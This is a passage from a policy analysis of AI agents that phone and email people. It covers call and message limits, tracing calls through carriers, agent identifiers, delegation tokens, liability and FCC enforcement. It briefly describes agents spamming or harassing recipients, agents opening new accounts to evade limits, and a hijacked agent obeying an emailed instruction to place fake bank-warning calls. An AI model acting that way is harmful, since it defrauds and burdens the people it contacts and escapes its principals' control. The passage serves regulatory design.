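Another option is a public register where recipients set limits that every platform has to follow. India has one for commercial calls, which lets people block calls by type of business, time of day and day of the week. A restaurant could use a similar register to refuse agents' calls from six to ten in the evening. A limit of ten calls an hour would be harder to enforce, because some central service would have to divide the ten among the platforms as the calls came in.

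### Five hours with one official

The anonymous Korean who boasted of using an agent to take up five hours of an official's day presents the opposite problem, because one principal made few calls. Suppose the agent made ten calls of half an hour each. In early 2024, 85% of Indian SIM cards averaged ten or fewer calls a day, so a call limit low enough to catch this agent would also catch many ordinary people. The agent never made two calls at once and contacted no new recipients, so only the 300 minutes it spent on calls with one office would stand out.

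A bucket of minutes would catch this. The office could give each principal 60 minutes to start with and add 15 every working day. A principal would then need at least 17 working days to use five hours. The office should count only time with a member of staff, since an agent on hold takes up no staff time. When a principal's minutes run out, the office could still accept written questions, so that nobody loses the right to an answer.

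The allowance should cover the principal's own calls as well as the agent's. Otherwise, people who need an agent to phone for them would face a limit that people with time to call all afternoon would not. To apply the allowance, the office has to recognise the principal each time, whichever number or platform the agent uses.

### Splitting traffic over many numbers

If each number is limited to 20 calls a day, a spammer needs 500 numbers to make 10,000 calls in a day. TRAI suspected that unregistered callers in India were similarly spreading calls across multiple lines with unlimited calling plans. In its April 2026 notice, the FCC asked what US mobile companies had done about bulk purchases of SIM cards.

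Senders can also stay under email limits by splitting their messages across accounts or domains. GMass, which sells software for mass emails from Gmail, tells customers that if they spread a campaign over several accounts, no account is likely to reach 5,000 messages a day. Google counts subdomains together with the main domain, but a spammer can buy more domains. Ten domains each sending 4,900 emails a day to Gmail would send 49,000 in total without any reaching the threshold.

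India's rule on five flagged numbers addresses splitting well because it counts a sender's numbers together, but it works only if the phone company knows that they belong to the same sender. Five hundred numbers registered with 500 stolen identities appear to belong to 500 people, and each number can make 20 calls. How well a limit works therefore depends on how well the provider checks its customers. Weak checks are an even bigger problem when an agent can open accounts by itself, since it can create the next account as soon as the last one reaches its limit.

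Users can get around limits without meaning to. Someone who uses Muse, Gemini and Grok Bot has three separate allowances, and no company sees the total. The platforms could share their users' identities, but this would let them build a record of everyone each person contacts.

An independent verifier could avoid this by giving each principal a different code for each recipient. The tax office would see the same code whenever an agent called on behalf of the same person, on any platform, and could count that person's minutes. A hospital would see a different code for that person, so the two could not use the codes to compare records. The verifier would know who is behind each code, so it would need strong safeguards.

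### Caps, earned allowances, fees and opt-outs

A fixed cap on calls and messages is easy to explain and enforce. However, it is the easiest limit to get around, because users can split their calls and messages among several accounts. It also means that a user with a spotless record has the same cap as one who signed up an hour ago.

A platform could raise an agent's allowance as the agent builds a record of good conduct. Google already expects email senders to increase their volume gradually. Each new agent could start with five calls a day, and the platform could double the allowance after each month without complaints, up to a maximum. A new account would then be worth little to a spammer. However, thieves would have more reason to steal an old account with a good record, and a patient fraudster could behave well for months before starting a scam.

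Such a system also needs to measure complaints by number for individual principals and by rate for platforms. India's threshold of three or five complaints works for one person's agent, but a platform that makes 100,000 calls a day would reach it constantly. Google's percentages work for platforms but not for agents that send few emails, as the agent with 40 emails shows.

Charging for every call raises a spammer's costs even if the calls are split among many numbers. From 2012 to 2020, India required phone companies to charge at least half a rupee for each text beyond 100 a day from one SIM card. Spammers with many SIM cards could avoid this fee by sending 100 texts a day from each. The telecom regulator, TRAI, dropped the charge because it thought its 2018 rules made it unnecessary, then asked in 2024 whether to bring back higher prices for heavy use.

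India's September 2026 rules allow a phone company that receives undeclared automated calls to charge the company that sent them up to 5 paise per call. An industry submission from CII (2026) had proposed a charge on commercial calls like the existing one on commercial texts. At the maximum rate, a million calls would cost 50,000 rupees (about $550). That cost might matter to a company that makes cheap sales calls, but a fraudster could recover it from a single victim.

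How well a fee works also depends on what it covers. BIF (2026), an industry forum, asked TRAI to charge for attempted calls as well as completed ones. For agents, this would discourage the constant redialling in the restaurant example. VIL (2026), the mobile operator Vodafone Idea, opposed exemptions for any sector because companies had mislabelled their texts to get a lower rate. TRAI still exempted calls from number ranges reserved for regulated commercial calls.

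A refundable deposit costs an honest user little in the long run. If each agent account required $20, a spammer with 500 accounts would have to put up $10,000 and could lose it all. TRAI has asked whether businesses that register to send commercial messages should pay deposits, which phone companies could keep if the businesses broke the rules. Even $20 could be a barrier for consumers. Someone independent would also have to check complaints before a platform kept the money, because a business that dislikes agents could complain about every call.

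Of these methods, only opt-outs let recipients decide how much contact is too much. Google requires bulk senders to include one-click unsubscribe in marketing emails and recommends that they act on requests within 48 hours. But one click may remove the recipient from only one mailing list. An individual email from an agent doesn't belong to a list, so a platform-wide opt-out like the one iLands added would be more useful.

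Some recipients would abuse a right to refuse every agent. A cable company that makes customers wait an hour to cancel has a reason to block software that can wait on hold for them. A small restaurant that refuses calls from agents does much less harm, because diners can eat elsewhere. A fair rule could let small businesses and private people refuse agents entirely. Large companies and public offices could limit the number and length of agents' calls and messages, but would have to keep some way for agents to reach them.

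### Heavy users and emergencies

Few people would notice a limit of 50 calls a day. In TRAI's figures for early 2024, 99.87% of SIM cards averaged no more than that. The other 0.13% were about 1.46 million cards, and some of their users were probably couriers or small traders, not spammers. These are averages over three months, so more people would exceed the limit on a busy day.

An ordinary person may also need an agent to make many calls in a day. Someone looking for a flat might ask it to phone 60 landlords. If each call uses a token, and the agent starts with five tokens and gains two an hour, it would reach the last landlord after 27.5 hours, even if it called all night. A school that has to tell 1,500 parents about a snow closure would need about a month. The person looking for a flat could ask the platform for a higher limit for a day, since the landlords have advertised. The school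 should verify its identity and arrange a higher limit before winter.

If an agent calls from its principal's own number, barring outgoing calls as a penalty also stops the principal from making calls, such as to a doctor. The platform should be able to stop the agent without affecting the principal's phone service. If the phone company has to act, it should leave the principal some way to make personal calls.

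US rules forbid phone companies from blocking calls to 911, and limits on agents should not apply to a first emergency call either. But an unlimited exemption would be dangerous, because thousands of agents reporting the same earthquake could overwhelm emergency call centres, as the FCC warns floods of illegal calls can. A platform could let an agent place one emergency call without a token and immediately connect the user to the operator. If the agent tried to call again about the same event, the platform could ask the user to confirm, and let the call through if the user didn't answer.

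## Tracing a call or message to the responsible party

Enforcing a volume limit or a disclosure rule requires finding out who broke it. On the US telephone network, a group run by the phone companies traces suspicious calls back to their source, one company at a time. Email has no such group, although the recipient can see more of the route. Both searches normally stop at whoever pays for the number or mailbox, which for an AI agent may be a platform with a million users.

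### How phone companies trace a call

Each year the FCC designates one organisation to trace suspected illegal robocalls. It has always chosen the Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which the trade association USTelecom leads. The group has to work backwards because each phone company knows only which company sent it the call, as the group's director explains (Bercu (2025), in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*).

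Under the Industry Traceback Group's *Policies and Procedures* (2022), staff enter the details of the call in an online portal, which notifies the recipient's phone company. That company finds the call in its records and names the company that passed it the call. The named company then gets the same request, and so on, until the search reaches the originating provider and its customer or can go no further.

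Since January 2024, every US provider has had 24 hours to answer a request to trace a call. Investigators used to need a separate subpoena for each company on the call's route, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller* (2025).

The phone company Crexendo has published its instructions to staff for answering requests to trace a call. Staff look for the call by number and time, then note the internet address from which it entered the network and any attestation level. If they find nothing, they list the systems they searched and don't guess where the call came from. Crexendo keeps the results for at least five years (O'Daniel, in *How To Respond to an ITG Traceback Request*).

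The ITG traces a call only if a credible source reports it, the ITG considers the traffic fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case justifies the use of its limited staff. A business can ask for a trace of abusive calls, but may have to pay. A restaurant's complaint about a persistent AI booking agent could easily fail to meet these conditions.

Tracing only selected calls makes sense for robocalls, because one traced call can reveal the source of a million identical ones. An agent's call to a restaurant may be unique, in which case tracing it resolves only one complaint.

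### How many traces, and where they end

The latest full-year figures from the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) in the FCC's reports to Congress are for 2024 and come from the group's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 |
| Traces of targeted live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 |
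| Average number of hops per trace | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed traces after which the caller was warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |

The 2024 total of 5,014 traces is about 14 a day for the whole country. The figures don't include the share of traces that reached the caller, so the 69% doesn't measure how often tracing succeeds. They also don't include an average duration, but Bercu says traces take "hours or days", compared with months in the past. If five companies each took their full 24 hours, a trace would last five days.

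TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of all traces ended abroad in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. These figures rely on providers' own statements about where they are, so some of the calls now traced to the United States may still come from abroad. The ITG found 30 or more new providers a month, most of which claimed to be in the United States. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that use throwaway domains to pass as American, then disappear and return under another name.

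### Where the trail breaks

The 24-hour rule covers domestic providers. If a call came from abroad, the ITG can identify the US company that let it in and the foreign company that sent it, but tracing it further depends on foreign cooperation. The FCC can have a foreign company's calls blocked, which protects Americans from further calls but doesn't identify the original caller.

Old networks that drop call signatures slow tracing, but phone companies can still trace a call by searching their call records. In 65% of the 2025 traces, the originating provider had signed the call, so the signature identified that provider directly. In about 1,000 traces, a company further along the route had signed with an A or B, and an investigator who trusted the signature would have started with the wrong company.

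SIM boxes, which place calls through many SIM cards, make one caller look like thousands of ordinary mobile subscribers. The ITG traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes during a special project in 2024. A trace may end at a prepaid card that nobody can link to a buyer. However, someone usually has to be in the country to look after the box, and the police can arrest that person.

A trace can also reach the right account without identifying the person responsible. For example, the FCC knew that the MarioCop accounts at Telnyx had made the calls, but not who had opened them. In about 7% of the traces completed in 2024, providers said that someone had hacked their customer's system or account, which means the trace led to a victim rather than the caller.

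Some records about phone companies are also false. Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator at AT&T and T-Mobile, found that the contact person listed for a provider called Chase Tech was a victim of identity theft and that the company's plan for preventing robocalls was a medical article about hysterectomies, according to Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*.

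Finally, some companies don't answer tracing requests. SK Teleco ignored 16 in the spring of 2025. It later said that its spam filter had caught them, but it still didn't supply the answers. The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) cut the company off from other US providers in June 2026, about 14 months after the first missed request. Walker counted 49 providers that had received more than five requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85% of them. The FCC removed 31 of these providers from its database, after an average of two years, and the other 18 were still listed. The 24-hour deadline for answering has little effect on a company that expects to keep operating for two years without meeting it.

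### Tracing an email

The recipient of an email can start tracing it without help. Every mail server that handles a message normally adds a "Received" line with the time and the server it came from, which most mail programs can show. A fraudster can add false lines before sending, so only the line from the recipient's own mail company is fully reliable. That line gives the internet address of the last server outside the company, and public registers show which hosting or mail company controls that address.

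The domain that signed the message is a second lead, since its registration record shows which registrar sold it. The record usually hides the owner's name, so anyone who wants the name has to ask the registrar, which may refuse without a court order.

The mailbox provider may have the most information, including its customer's payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. US police can get these records with a subpoena, but generally need a warrant for the messages themselves. A private person can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court for a subpoena. Police can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable once for another 90. However, no general US law requires providers to create login records or keep them until someone asks.

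An email trace is therefore easier to start than a phone trace but often less successful. No mail company has to answer trace requests within 24 hours, and no regulator can remove a mail company from a list that others must check. If an agent runs its own mail server, as Tenner did, the last company with useful records may be the one that rents out the server.

### From the customer to the run

Tracing an agent's call or message has to continue past the phone or mailbox customer to the platform, then to the principal, and finally to the run, which is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to its last action. A principal may have several runs in progress at once, and the record of the right one can show whether the principal asked for what happened. In the Korean cases, it would show whether the user wanted to wear officials down or the agent had got stuck.

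No US law sets out which records all these companies must keep for agents. The schedule below is one possibility.

| Party | Records | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Phone companies on the route | Both numbers, time, previous and next company, signature | Two years |
| Channel provider | Who held the number or mailbox and when, plus the platform's code for each contact | Four years |
| Agent platform: contact record | Account, run, recipient and exact time | Four years |
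| Agent platform: content record | Instructions, software version, actions, and the transcript or messages | 90 days, or until any complaint is settled |
| Whoever checked the principal's identity | Name and evidence of the check | Four years after the account closes |

Two years matches the ITG's minimum for keeping its own trace data, and four years matches the FCC's proposal for phone companies' customer records. The content record needs a shorter limit because it is much more sensitive. Ninety days should be enough for a restaurant to notice a false booking and complain. A complaint would stop the platform from deleting its records of that run.

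Tracing a call requires its exact time. If a platform uses one phone number for thousands of people, "Friday evening" could match hundreds of calls. When an agent starts another agent, the second run's record must also include the first run's number, or the trail will stop at an agent that no person directly instructed.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies will generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. But an assistant that books tables would not normally count as high-risk, so these logging rules would not cover many of the agents most likely to phone strangers.

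### Identifiers and proof of delegation

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues propose an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare it to aircraft identification, where an ID can refer to one particular Boeing 747 but also lead to information about other planes of the same type. Similarly, an agent's ID could identify one run and lead to known problems with the underlying system. The researchers consider IDs most useful where a system can have large effects, such as when it can contact real people.

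An ID for a run doesn't by itself show who is responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, therefore treats "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company, as a separate component. Another component, certification, supports claims about how the agent behaves. An agent ID can hold both kinds of information. These tools are part of what the paper calls "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents, which also include ways to report incidents and undo harmful actions. The paper is a research agenda, and much of what it describes still has to be built.

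*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, deals with a narrower problem, which is how an agent can prove that someone gave it permission. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The proposal uses three digital tokens:

1. The user's ID token comes from a company that has authenticated the user.
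2. The agent's ID token describes the agent and who provides it.
3. The delegation token connects the two and states what the agent may do, with limits such as an expiry date.

A booking system could check the signatures on these tokens and refuse any request outside the stated limits. For example, if a user allowed an agent to book a table for up to six people before Friday, the system would reject an attempt to book a private room for 40. The researchers also propose turning instructions in ordinary language into fixed permissions that software can enforce, so that the limits don't depend on how the agent interprets the wording.

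The delegation token would be strong evidence in a dispute, but it proves only what the user authorised, not what the agent said on the phone. A restaurant host who answers an ordinary call can't inspect a token, so the restaurant's phone company or booking software would have to. If the user opened the original account with a stolen identity, the name could be wrong even if every signature is valid.

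In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes demonstrating how existing standards could identify agents, limit their access and connect their actions to human authorisation. It mainly covers agents that organisations use within their own systems. The work could improve platforms' internal records, but it would not give a restaurant a way to trace a stranger's agent.

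Several parts of such a system already exist. Many websites and apps use OAuth and OpenID Connect. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, which identifies the platform but not the user. MultiMail puts information about an agent's operator in a signed email label, and the ITG has a working portal for phone companies. These parts lack a common link that would connect a phone company's record of a call to the right run at an agent platform.

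### One complaint, traced twice

The host at a Chicago restaurant answers eleven calls between six and seven on a Friday evening. On each call, an AI assistant asks to move a booking for six people to eight o'clock, and the host finds no such booking. The owner complains on Saturday.

In the first scenario, nobody has kept the extra records, so the owner has only a phone number and the times of the calls. The ITG might turn the case down, but if it agrees to help, the restaurant's phone company names a long-distance carrier, which names a wholesale carrier. The wholesale carrier, which put the calls onto the network, names its customer, a channel provider. The channel provider names an agent platform. If each of the four companies takes a day, the owner has the platform's name by Wednesday.

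The platform uses the number for 3,000 people and records only how many calls are made in total. It can't tell which user's agent phoned the restaurant, so it blocks all its agents from calling there. This stops the calls but also prevents genuine bookings. If someone was harassing the restaurant, that person keeps the account and can harass another restaurant the same evening.

With the records, each call carries the platform's name and a code for the run. The owner's phone shows the name, so the owner can complain to the platform without going through the ITG. The platform searches its records for the restaurant's number and the call times, and finds one run. The user behind it had asked the agent to move a booking at a restaurant with the same name in another suburb. The agent had picked the wrong number and tried again each time it was told there was no such booking.

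The platform stops the run, corrects the number and apologises to the owner. This takes minutes once somebody reads the complaint, and the owner never needs the user's name.

If the log instead contains the instruction "keep ringing until they give in", the platform suspends the account and preserves the record. If the owner sues, a court can order the platform to identify the account and order whoever verified the user to supply the name. The identity could still turn out to be stolen, but investigators would have payment and login records to follow and proof of what the user told the agent to do.

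Calls signed under STIR/SHAKEN already have a field for a reference code, which lets the originating provider mark the source of a call without naming the customer. The provider could identify each agent run by assigning it a different code. Old networks would still strip the code out, so the platform and channel provider would need to keep their own copies.

### Public and sealed identifiers

Complete records of an agent's calls and emails would reveal private details about its principal, such as which clinic they use, whether they have hired a divorce lawyer and which debts they are disputing. They would also contain the words of people who answered the phone but never chose to use the platform. Once the records exist, people will ask for them for other purposes. The ITG received 330 subpoenas and similar demands in 2024, up from 198 the year before, and it holds much less about each caller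 than an agent platform would.

A public identifier would give each agent a permanent code that every recipient can see. A restaurant could recognise a troublesome agent and block it without anyone's help, and several restaurants could compare their complaints. But a pharmacy and an employer could also compare codes and learn that they were dealing with the same person. If a list matching codes to names leaked, it would reveal who was behind every call and message recorded under those codes.

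To outsiders, a sealed identifier is a meaningless code, and only the company that issued it can connect it to an account. The Industry Traceback Group recommends a similar separation to governments in Southeast Asia. Under the model in its *U.S.–ASEAN Regional Traceback Workshop* (2026), the only question asked across borders is "Who handed this call to you?" Investigators have to obtain the customer's identity separately, under national law.

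Splitting the identity information between two parties would protect it better. The platform would know which account a code belongs to, and an independent verifier would know which person is behind the account, so a thief who broke into only one of them could not link codes to people. Access to both sets of records would require a court order, except in emergencies. The ITG already shares call records without a subpoena when someone's life is in danger, and asks for the paperwork afterwards.

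The main weakness of a sealed identifier is that the recipient depends on the platform. Few restaurants will hire a lawyer over one evening of nuisance calls, so the platform should have to stop a run when it receives a reasonable complaint, without revealing anyone's name. A careless platform could also issue codes that it can't match to a run. A regulator could check for this by using the platform's agent to call a test number, then reporting the call and seeing whether the platform can find the run.

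For consumer assistants, it is better to make the platform's name public and use a separate sealed code for each recipient, like the codes for counting a principal's minutes. The restaurant could then block one caller without learning who the caller is.

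## Assigning liability and enforcing the rules

Tracing an agent's call can lead to four parties: the principal who gave the instruction, the platform that ran the agent, the channel provider that supplied the number, and the developer of the AI model. No federal law specifies which of them is liable for the call. Courts would have to apply older rules about who "makes" a call, and whoever wins would then have to collect the money or stop the caller.

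### Who makes a call

The TCPA forbids anyone to "make" an artificial-voice call to a mobile phone, or "initiate" one to a home, without consent. Congress defined neither verb. In 2015 the FCC decided that the caller is whoever takes the steps needed to physically place the call, or whoever is so involved in placing it that the law should treat them as having initiated it.

The FCC applied this test to two apps that sent invitations by text. TextMe's users pressed a button to invite friends, chose which friends, and pressed another button to send, so the FCC treated them as the senders. Glide texted everyone in a user's contact list with little input from the user, so the FCC treated Glide as the sender. The FCC also said a calling platform may count as the caller if it knowingly lets customers use it for unlawful calls. Since the *McLaughlin* decision in 2025, courts no longer have to follow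 the FCC's test in private suits, though they have few better tests to use.

Under a 2013 FCC ruling, a company may also be liable for calls that a telemarketer makes to sell its products. This applies if the company authorised the calls, led others to believe it had, or knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury held the satellite TV company Dish liable for about 51,000 calls by one of its dealers to people on the Do Not Call list. The judge tripled the jury's award to $1,200 a call, about $61 million in total, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2019.

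These rules cover relationships between people and companies. Traditional agency law treats a computer program as a tool that cannot be anyone's agent, however independently it acts, so a principal can't blame an AI agent the way an employer might blame a rogue employee. Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

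The same approach makes sense for an agent's promises. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A diner whose agent books the wrong date should likewise bear the loss, unless the platform caused the error.

### A call the user asked for

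A user who tells an assistant to phone a particular plumber's mobile at nine in the morning has chosen the recipient, purpose and time, much as TextMe's users did, and so probably legally counts as the caller. If the plumber hadn't consented, the user could owe $500. A court could also hold the platform liable, because its software dialled the number and supplied the artificial voice that made consent necessary.

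Many requests are vaguer, such as "find me a plumber", and leave the software to decide whom to phone and how often to try again. The platform then starts to resemble Glide, and the case against it grows stronger as the user decides less. Holding the platform liable is also fairer, because few users know that a call to a plumber's mobile may need consent, while the platform can check the type of number before it dials.

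A platform's terms may require users to cover its losses. Such a clause can settle who pays in the end, but it doesn't stop a third party, such as a plumber, from suing the platform.

### A call nobody asked for

An agent whose only instruction is to earn money might phone strangers to sell them research. No person would have chosen whom to call, but a court is unlikely to conclude that nobody made the calls, because the TCPA's basic penalty of $500 doesn't depend on intent. The founder of iLands said there was no "human orchestration" behind its agents' emails, but that would be a weak defence if the agents had made phone calls.

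The principal should be liable for an agent's calls if the instruction made them likely, as when someone tells an agent to sell to strangers and it calls them. If a user asks for a restaurant table and the agent phones a police tip line, the platform should be liable, because it chose the software and could have restricted the numbers the agent dials.

A developer that only licenses its AI model to platforms doesn't choose the recipient or place the call, so a recipient would probably have to sue it for negligence or a defective product. Those claims fit injuries and financial losses better than wasted time. The European Union's new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would rarely help with nuisance calls. When Google or Meta makes both the model and the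 assistant, it can be liable as the platform.

### A call by a hijacked agent

A stranger might email an agent an instruction to phone 200 people with a fake bank warning. Under the FCC's test, the stranger is probably involved enough in the calls to count as having initiated them, but the recipients may never find out who it was. The principal neither wanted nor authorised the calls, but would be in a worse legal position after ignoring reports about them.

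The platform is the most realistic defendant because it can stop the calls and runs the software that followed the stranger's instructions. However, making it pay $500 for every call would be harsh if no reasonable precaution could have prevented the attack. A better rule would set out the precautions a platform must take and penalise it for skipping them. The channel provider and the carriers would usually be liable only for breaching their own duties, unless they knew about the illegal calls and did nothing.

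### Early lawsuits over AI calls

Two cases from 2025 involve companies that sell AI callers or receptionists. In August, a federal judge in California allowed a customer's suit to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI takes phone orders for Domino's. The customer alleged that the company had listened to her call without her consent. The judge held that ConverseNow could count as an outsider to the conversation, because she plausibly alleged that it could use the recording for its own purposes. A platform that trains its models on users' calls may therefore find it harder to argue that it is merely a tool of those users.

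In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold software for sales calls, over its claims about how much money customers would make. That case protects Air AI's customers, not the people its software called. Neither case settles who counts as the caller when an agent makes a call.

### The largest fine and the money collected

The FCC imposed its largest robocall fine on the operation behind the five billion car-warranty calls. The FCC's *In the Matter of Sumco Panama SA* describes the operation as an international network of companies and associates. Fierce Network's *FCC fines auto warranty robocallers nearly $300 million* reports that two of the network's central figures, Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones, were already under lifetime telemarketing bans at the time of the fine.

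The fine was $299,997,000, including a 100% increase for "neighbor spoofing", according to Manatt's *FCC Reaches New Heights With $300M Robocall Fine*. Neighbor spoofing means displaying a number that looks local to the recipient. The fine comes to about six cents for each of the five billion calls.

The network is unlikely to pay. Commsrisk notes that Cox settled an earlier case in 2013 without paying a fine. Between 2015 and 2019, the FCC fined robocallers $208 million and the government collected $6,790, or about one dollar in every 30,000, according to Techdirt's *FCC Hits Robocall Scammers With $300 Million Fine That Still Somehow Means*. The FCC has to pass unpaid fines to the Justice Department, and a spokesman said that many of the callers were individuals or small operations that sometimes could not pay in full (My TechDecisions).

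The Federal Trade Commission has had more success collecting in its cases. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, an In Compliance Magazine article, says the agency's legal actions had brought in about $121 million of $1.5 billion since 2004, or 8%. The article attributes the $1.5 billion to FCC orders, but the figure probably refers to the Federal Trade Commission's own cases. Both sets of figures are several years old.

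Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said car-warranty calls had fallen by 99%. The drop followed a July 2022 order requiring phone companies to stop carrying the network's traffic. That order came a year before the fine, so the drop is better evidence that disconnection works than that fines do. The callers could also have moved on to other scams, which would not show up in a count of warranty calls.

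### FCC v. AT&T

In 2024 the FCC fined four mobile carriers about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid and then challenged the fines in court, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. On June 4, 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains.

The FCC won because its fines aren't binding on their own. A fined company can pay and then appeal to a court that sits without a jury and largely accepts the FCC's findings of fact. Or it can do nothing, and the Justice Department has five years to sue. If it sues, the government must prove its whole case from the beginning, before a jury if the company wants one. Until a court orders payment, the company owes no interest and faces no penalty for waiting, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against it in other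 proceedings.

The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay, although a trial is expensive and an unresolved fine can damage a company's reputation. The Justice Department could also decline to bring some cases. The ruling changes little for robocallers who never paid their fines, but it matters more to solvent companies such as Telnyx, whose proposed fine would become binding only after a final FCC order and a court judgment. A large agent platform could also wait for a court judgment, delaying payment for years.

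### The case against Voxbeam

In April 2026 the FCC proposed another $4.5 million fine, this time against Voxbeam, a wholesale carrier in Florida. The case began with a bank's complaint in July 2024, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026). Callers had made their caller ID show the fraud-reporting number printed on the bank's debit cards, and some customers lost money. Investigators traced one of these calls to Axfone, a Czech phone company, which said its customer was "Tyler Perry".

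Axfone had never appeared in the Robocall Mitigation Database, so US carriers were not allowed to accept calls directly from it if they displayed American numbers. Between March 31 and April 2, 2025, Voxbeam carried 60,873 such calls, many of which displayed the numbers of large banks. Axfone had been a Voxbeam customer since 2012 but had placed no calls since 2018, and Voxbeam had no procedure for checking whether old customers were in the database.

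FCC staff verified 2,250 of the calls. At $2,500 each, these came to $5,625,000. The FCC reduced this by 20% because Voxbeam had blocked Axfone within a day of the first trace request. The proposed fine was therefore $4.5 million, or about $74 for each of the 60,873 calls.

Voxbeam described the calls as an exploit of a dormant account. That matters little to the charge, because the FCC only has to show that Voxbeam accepted calls from an unlisted company. It doesn't have to prove that Voxbeam knew about any fraud, or even that a particular call was fraudulent. Similar duties would suit agent platforms well, because a regulator can check whether a platform verified a user or kept its records much more easily than it can establish what the platform knew about one conversation. The discount for quick action also gives a platform a reason to stop a hijacked agent at once.

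### Removing companies from the network

The FCC doesn't need a jury to remove a phone company from the database. In December 2024 it told 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. On August 6, 2025 it removed 185 of them for deficient filings and for apparently taking part in illegal robocall campaigns or failing to help investigators, according to the FCC (2025). Each of the 185 had appeared in at least one trace as the originating provider, the first US company to accept a call from abroad, or a company that failed to respond (FCC (2025)).

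On August 25, the FCC removed another 1,203 providers from its Robocall Mitigation Database because their filings lacked required information. Other carriers had two business days to stop accepting their calls. The August removals eliminated about 13.7% of all filings, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*.

This implies that the database shrank from roughly 10,100 filings to 8,700. By July 2026 it held more than 11,000, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Some of the growth may come from mobile resellers, which the FCC had reminded in February of their duty to file. But the removals didn't keep the list of permitted companies shorter for long.

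They also had little effect on who can sign calls. After the December 2024 order, the STIR/SHAKEN governance authority (STI-GA) compared the FCC's list with its own and found only 52 companies that might lose their signing permits. By the end of 2025, seven faced revocation. STI-GA explains that some companies had a second valid filing under the name of an owner or affiliate, some had merged, and others had quickly corrected their filings with the FCC's help. STI-GA moved slowly to avoid revoking a permit by mistake.

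Most companies on the FCC's list probably had no permit to lose. In July 2026, companies claimed in 6,689 database filings that they had fully or partly introduced call signing, but only 2,143 companies held a permit. A removed company gains little from signing its calls, since other carriers must refuse them anyway. The remaining permits are more concerning if the same people keep operating through an affiliate.

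Some people come back under new names. The FCC says One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The agency also suspects that people create dummy filings in advance to use when they lose their current ones.

### The 2026 database proposal

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to check filings before they appear in the database and to shorten the response time in its faster removal procedure from ten days to five. It also asked whether it could remove a company without hearing from it first in the worst cases. It might also bar individuals from the database for years or permanently, to keep them from returning through a new company.

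Another idea is to require a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the company can't. The FCC could then collect a fine once a court had ordered payment. This would address the worst weakness of robocall fines, but the FCC asks whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years. With that exemption, the cost would fall on start-ups such as AgentPhone but not on established suppliers such as Telnyx.

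For agents, the most important part of the proposal is who has to file. The FCC believes that "voice service" already includes dialling platforms, cloud services and call centres if they provide calls to customers using US phone numbers. AgentPhone seems to fit this description, but it is less clear whether Muse does. Meta could argue that it is a customer of the phone service rather than a company that provides it to others. The FCC asks for help with this distinction.

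A platform that has to file can also have its filing removed. Removal would stop a careless platform within days, but it would also cut off every honest user. The FCC proposes that removed companies warn their customers, and carriers must still accept emergency calls. Even so, a regulator would probably hesitate to disconnect an assistant with millions of users over a few hundred bad calls. The power to make a platform suspend particular accounts would be more useful.

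The FCC also asks whether to remove companies that "knew or should have known" they were enabling illegal calls, a standard it rejected in 2023 as unrealistic. Carriers don't hear the calls they handle, but an agent platform's software takes part in every conversation and may keep a transcript, so the platform would have a much harder time claiming it couldn't have known.

### What state attorneys general have done

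In November 2026, 49 attorneys general of states and territories largely supported the proposal. They want the FCC to vet all information before a company can send calls, demand evidence of solvency, and publish the old filings of removed companies, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Published filings would help a carrier notice that a new customer has the same address as a company the FCC removed last year.

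The attorneys general can also sue over a pattern of calls that violate the TCPA and recover the same amounts per call as private plaintiffs. Their joint task force often starts with a warning letter, as it did with 37 small phone companies in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *AGs Call Out Major Providers in Ongoing Robocall Crackdown*, the task force reports that 13 companies left the database, 19 stopped appearing in traces, and at least four closed high-risk accounts.

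These results may overstate the letters' effect. Seven of the 37 companies were among those the FCC had removed, apparently before the letters went out. A company can also disappear from traces by changing its name. In late October 2026, more than a year after the letters, the FCC ordered six of the 37 to fix their robocall protections or risk losing access to the network. The task force has since turned to four of the country's largest intermediate carriers, which have more to lose and can't easily reappear under another name.

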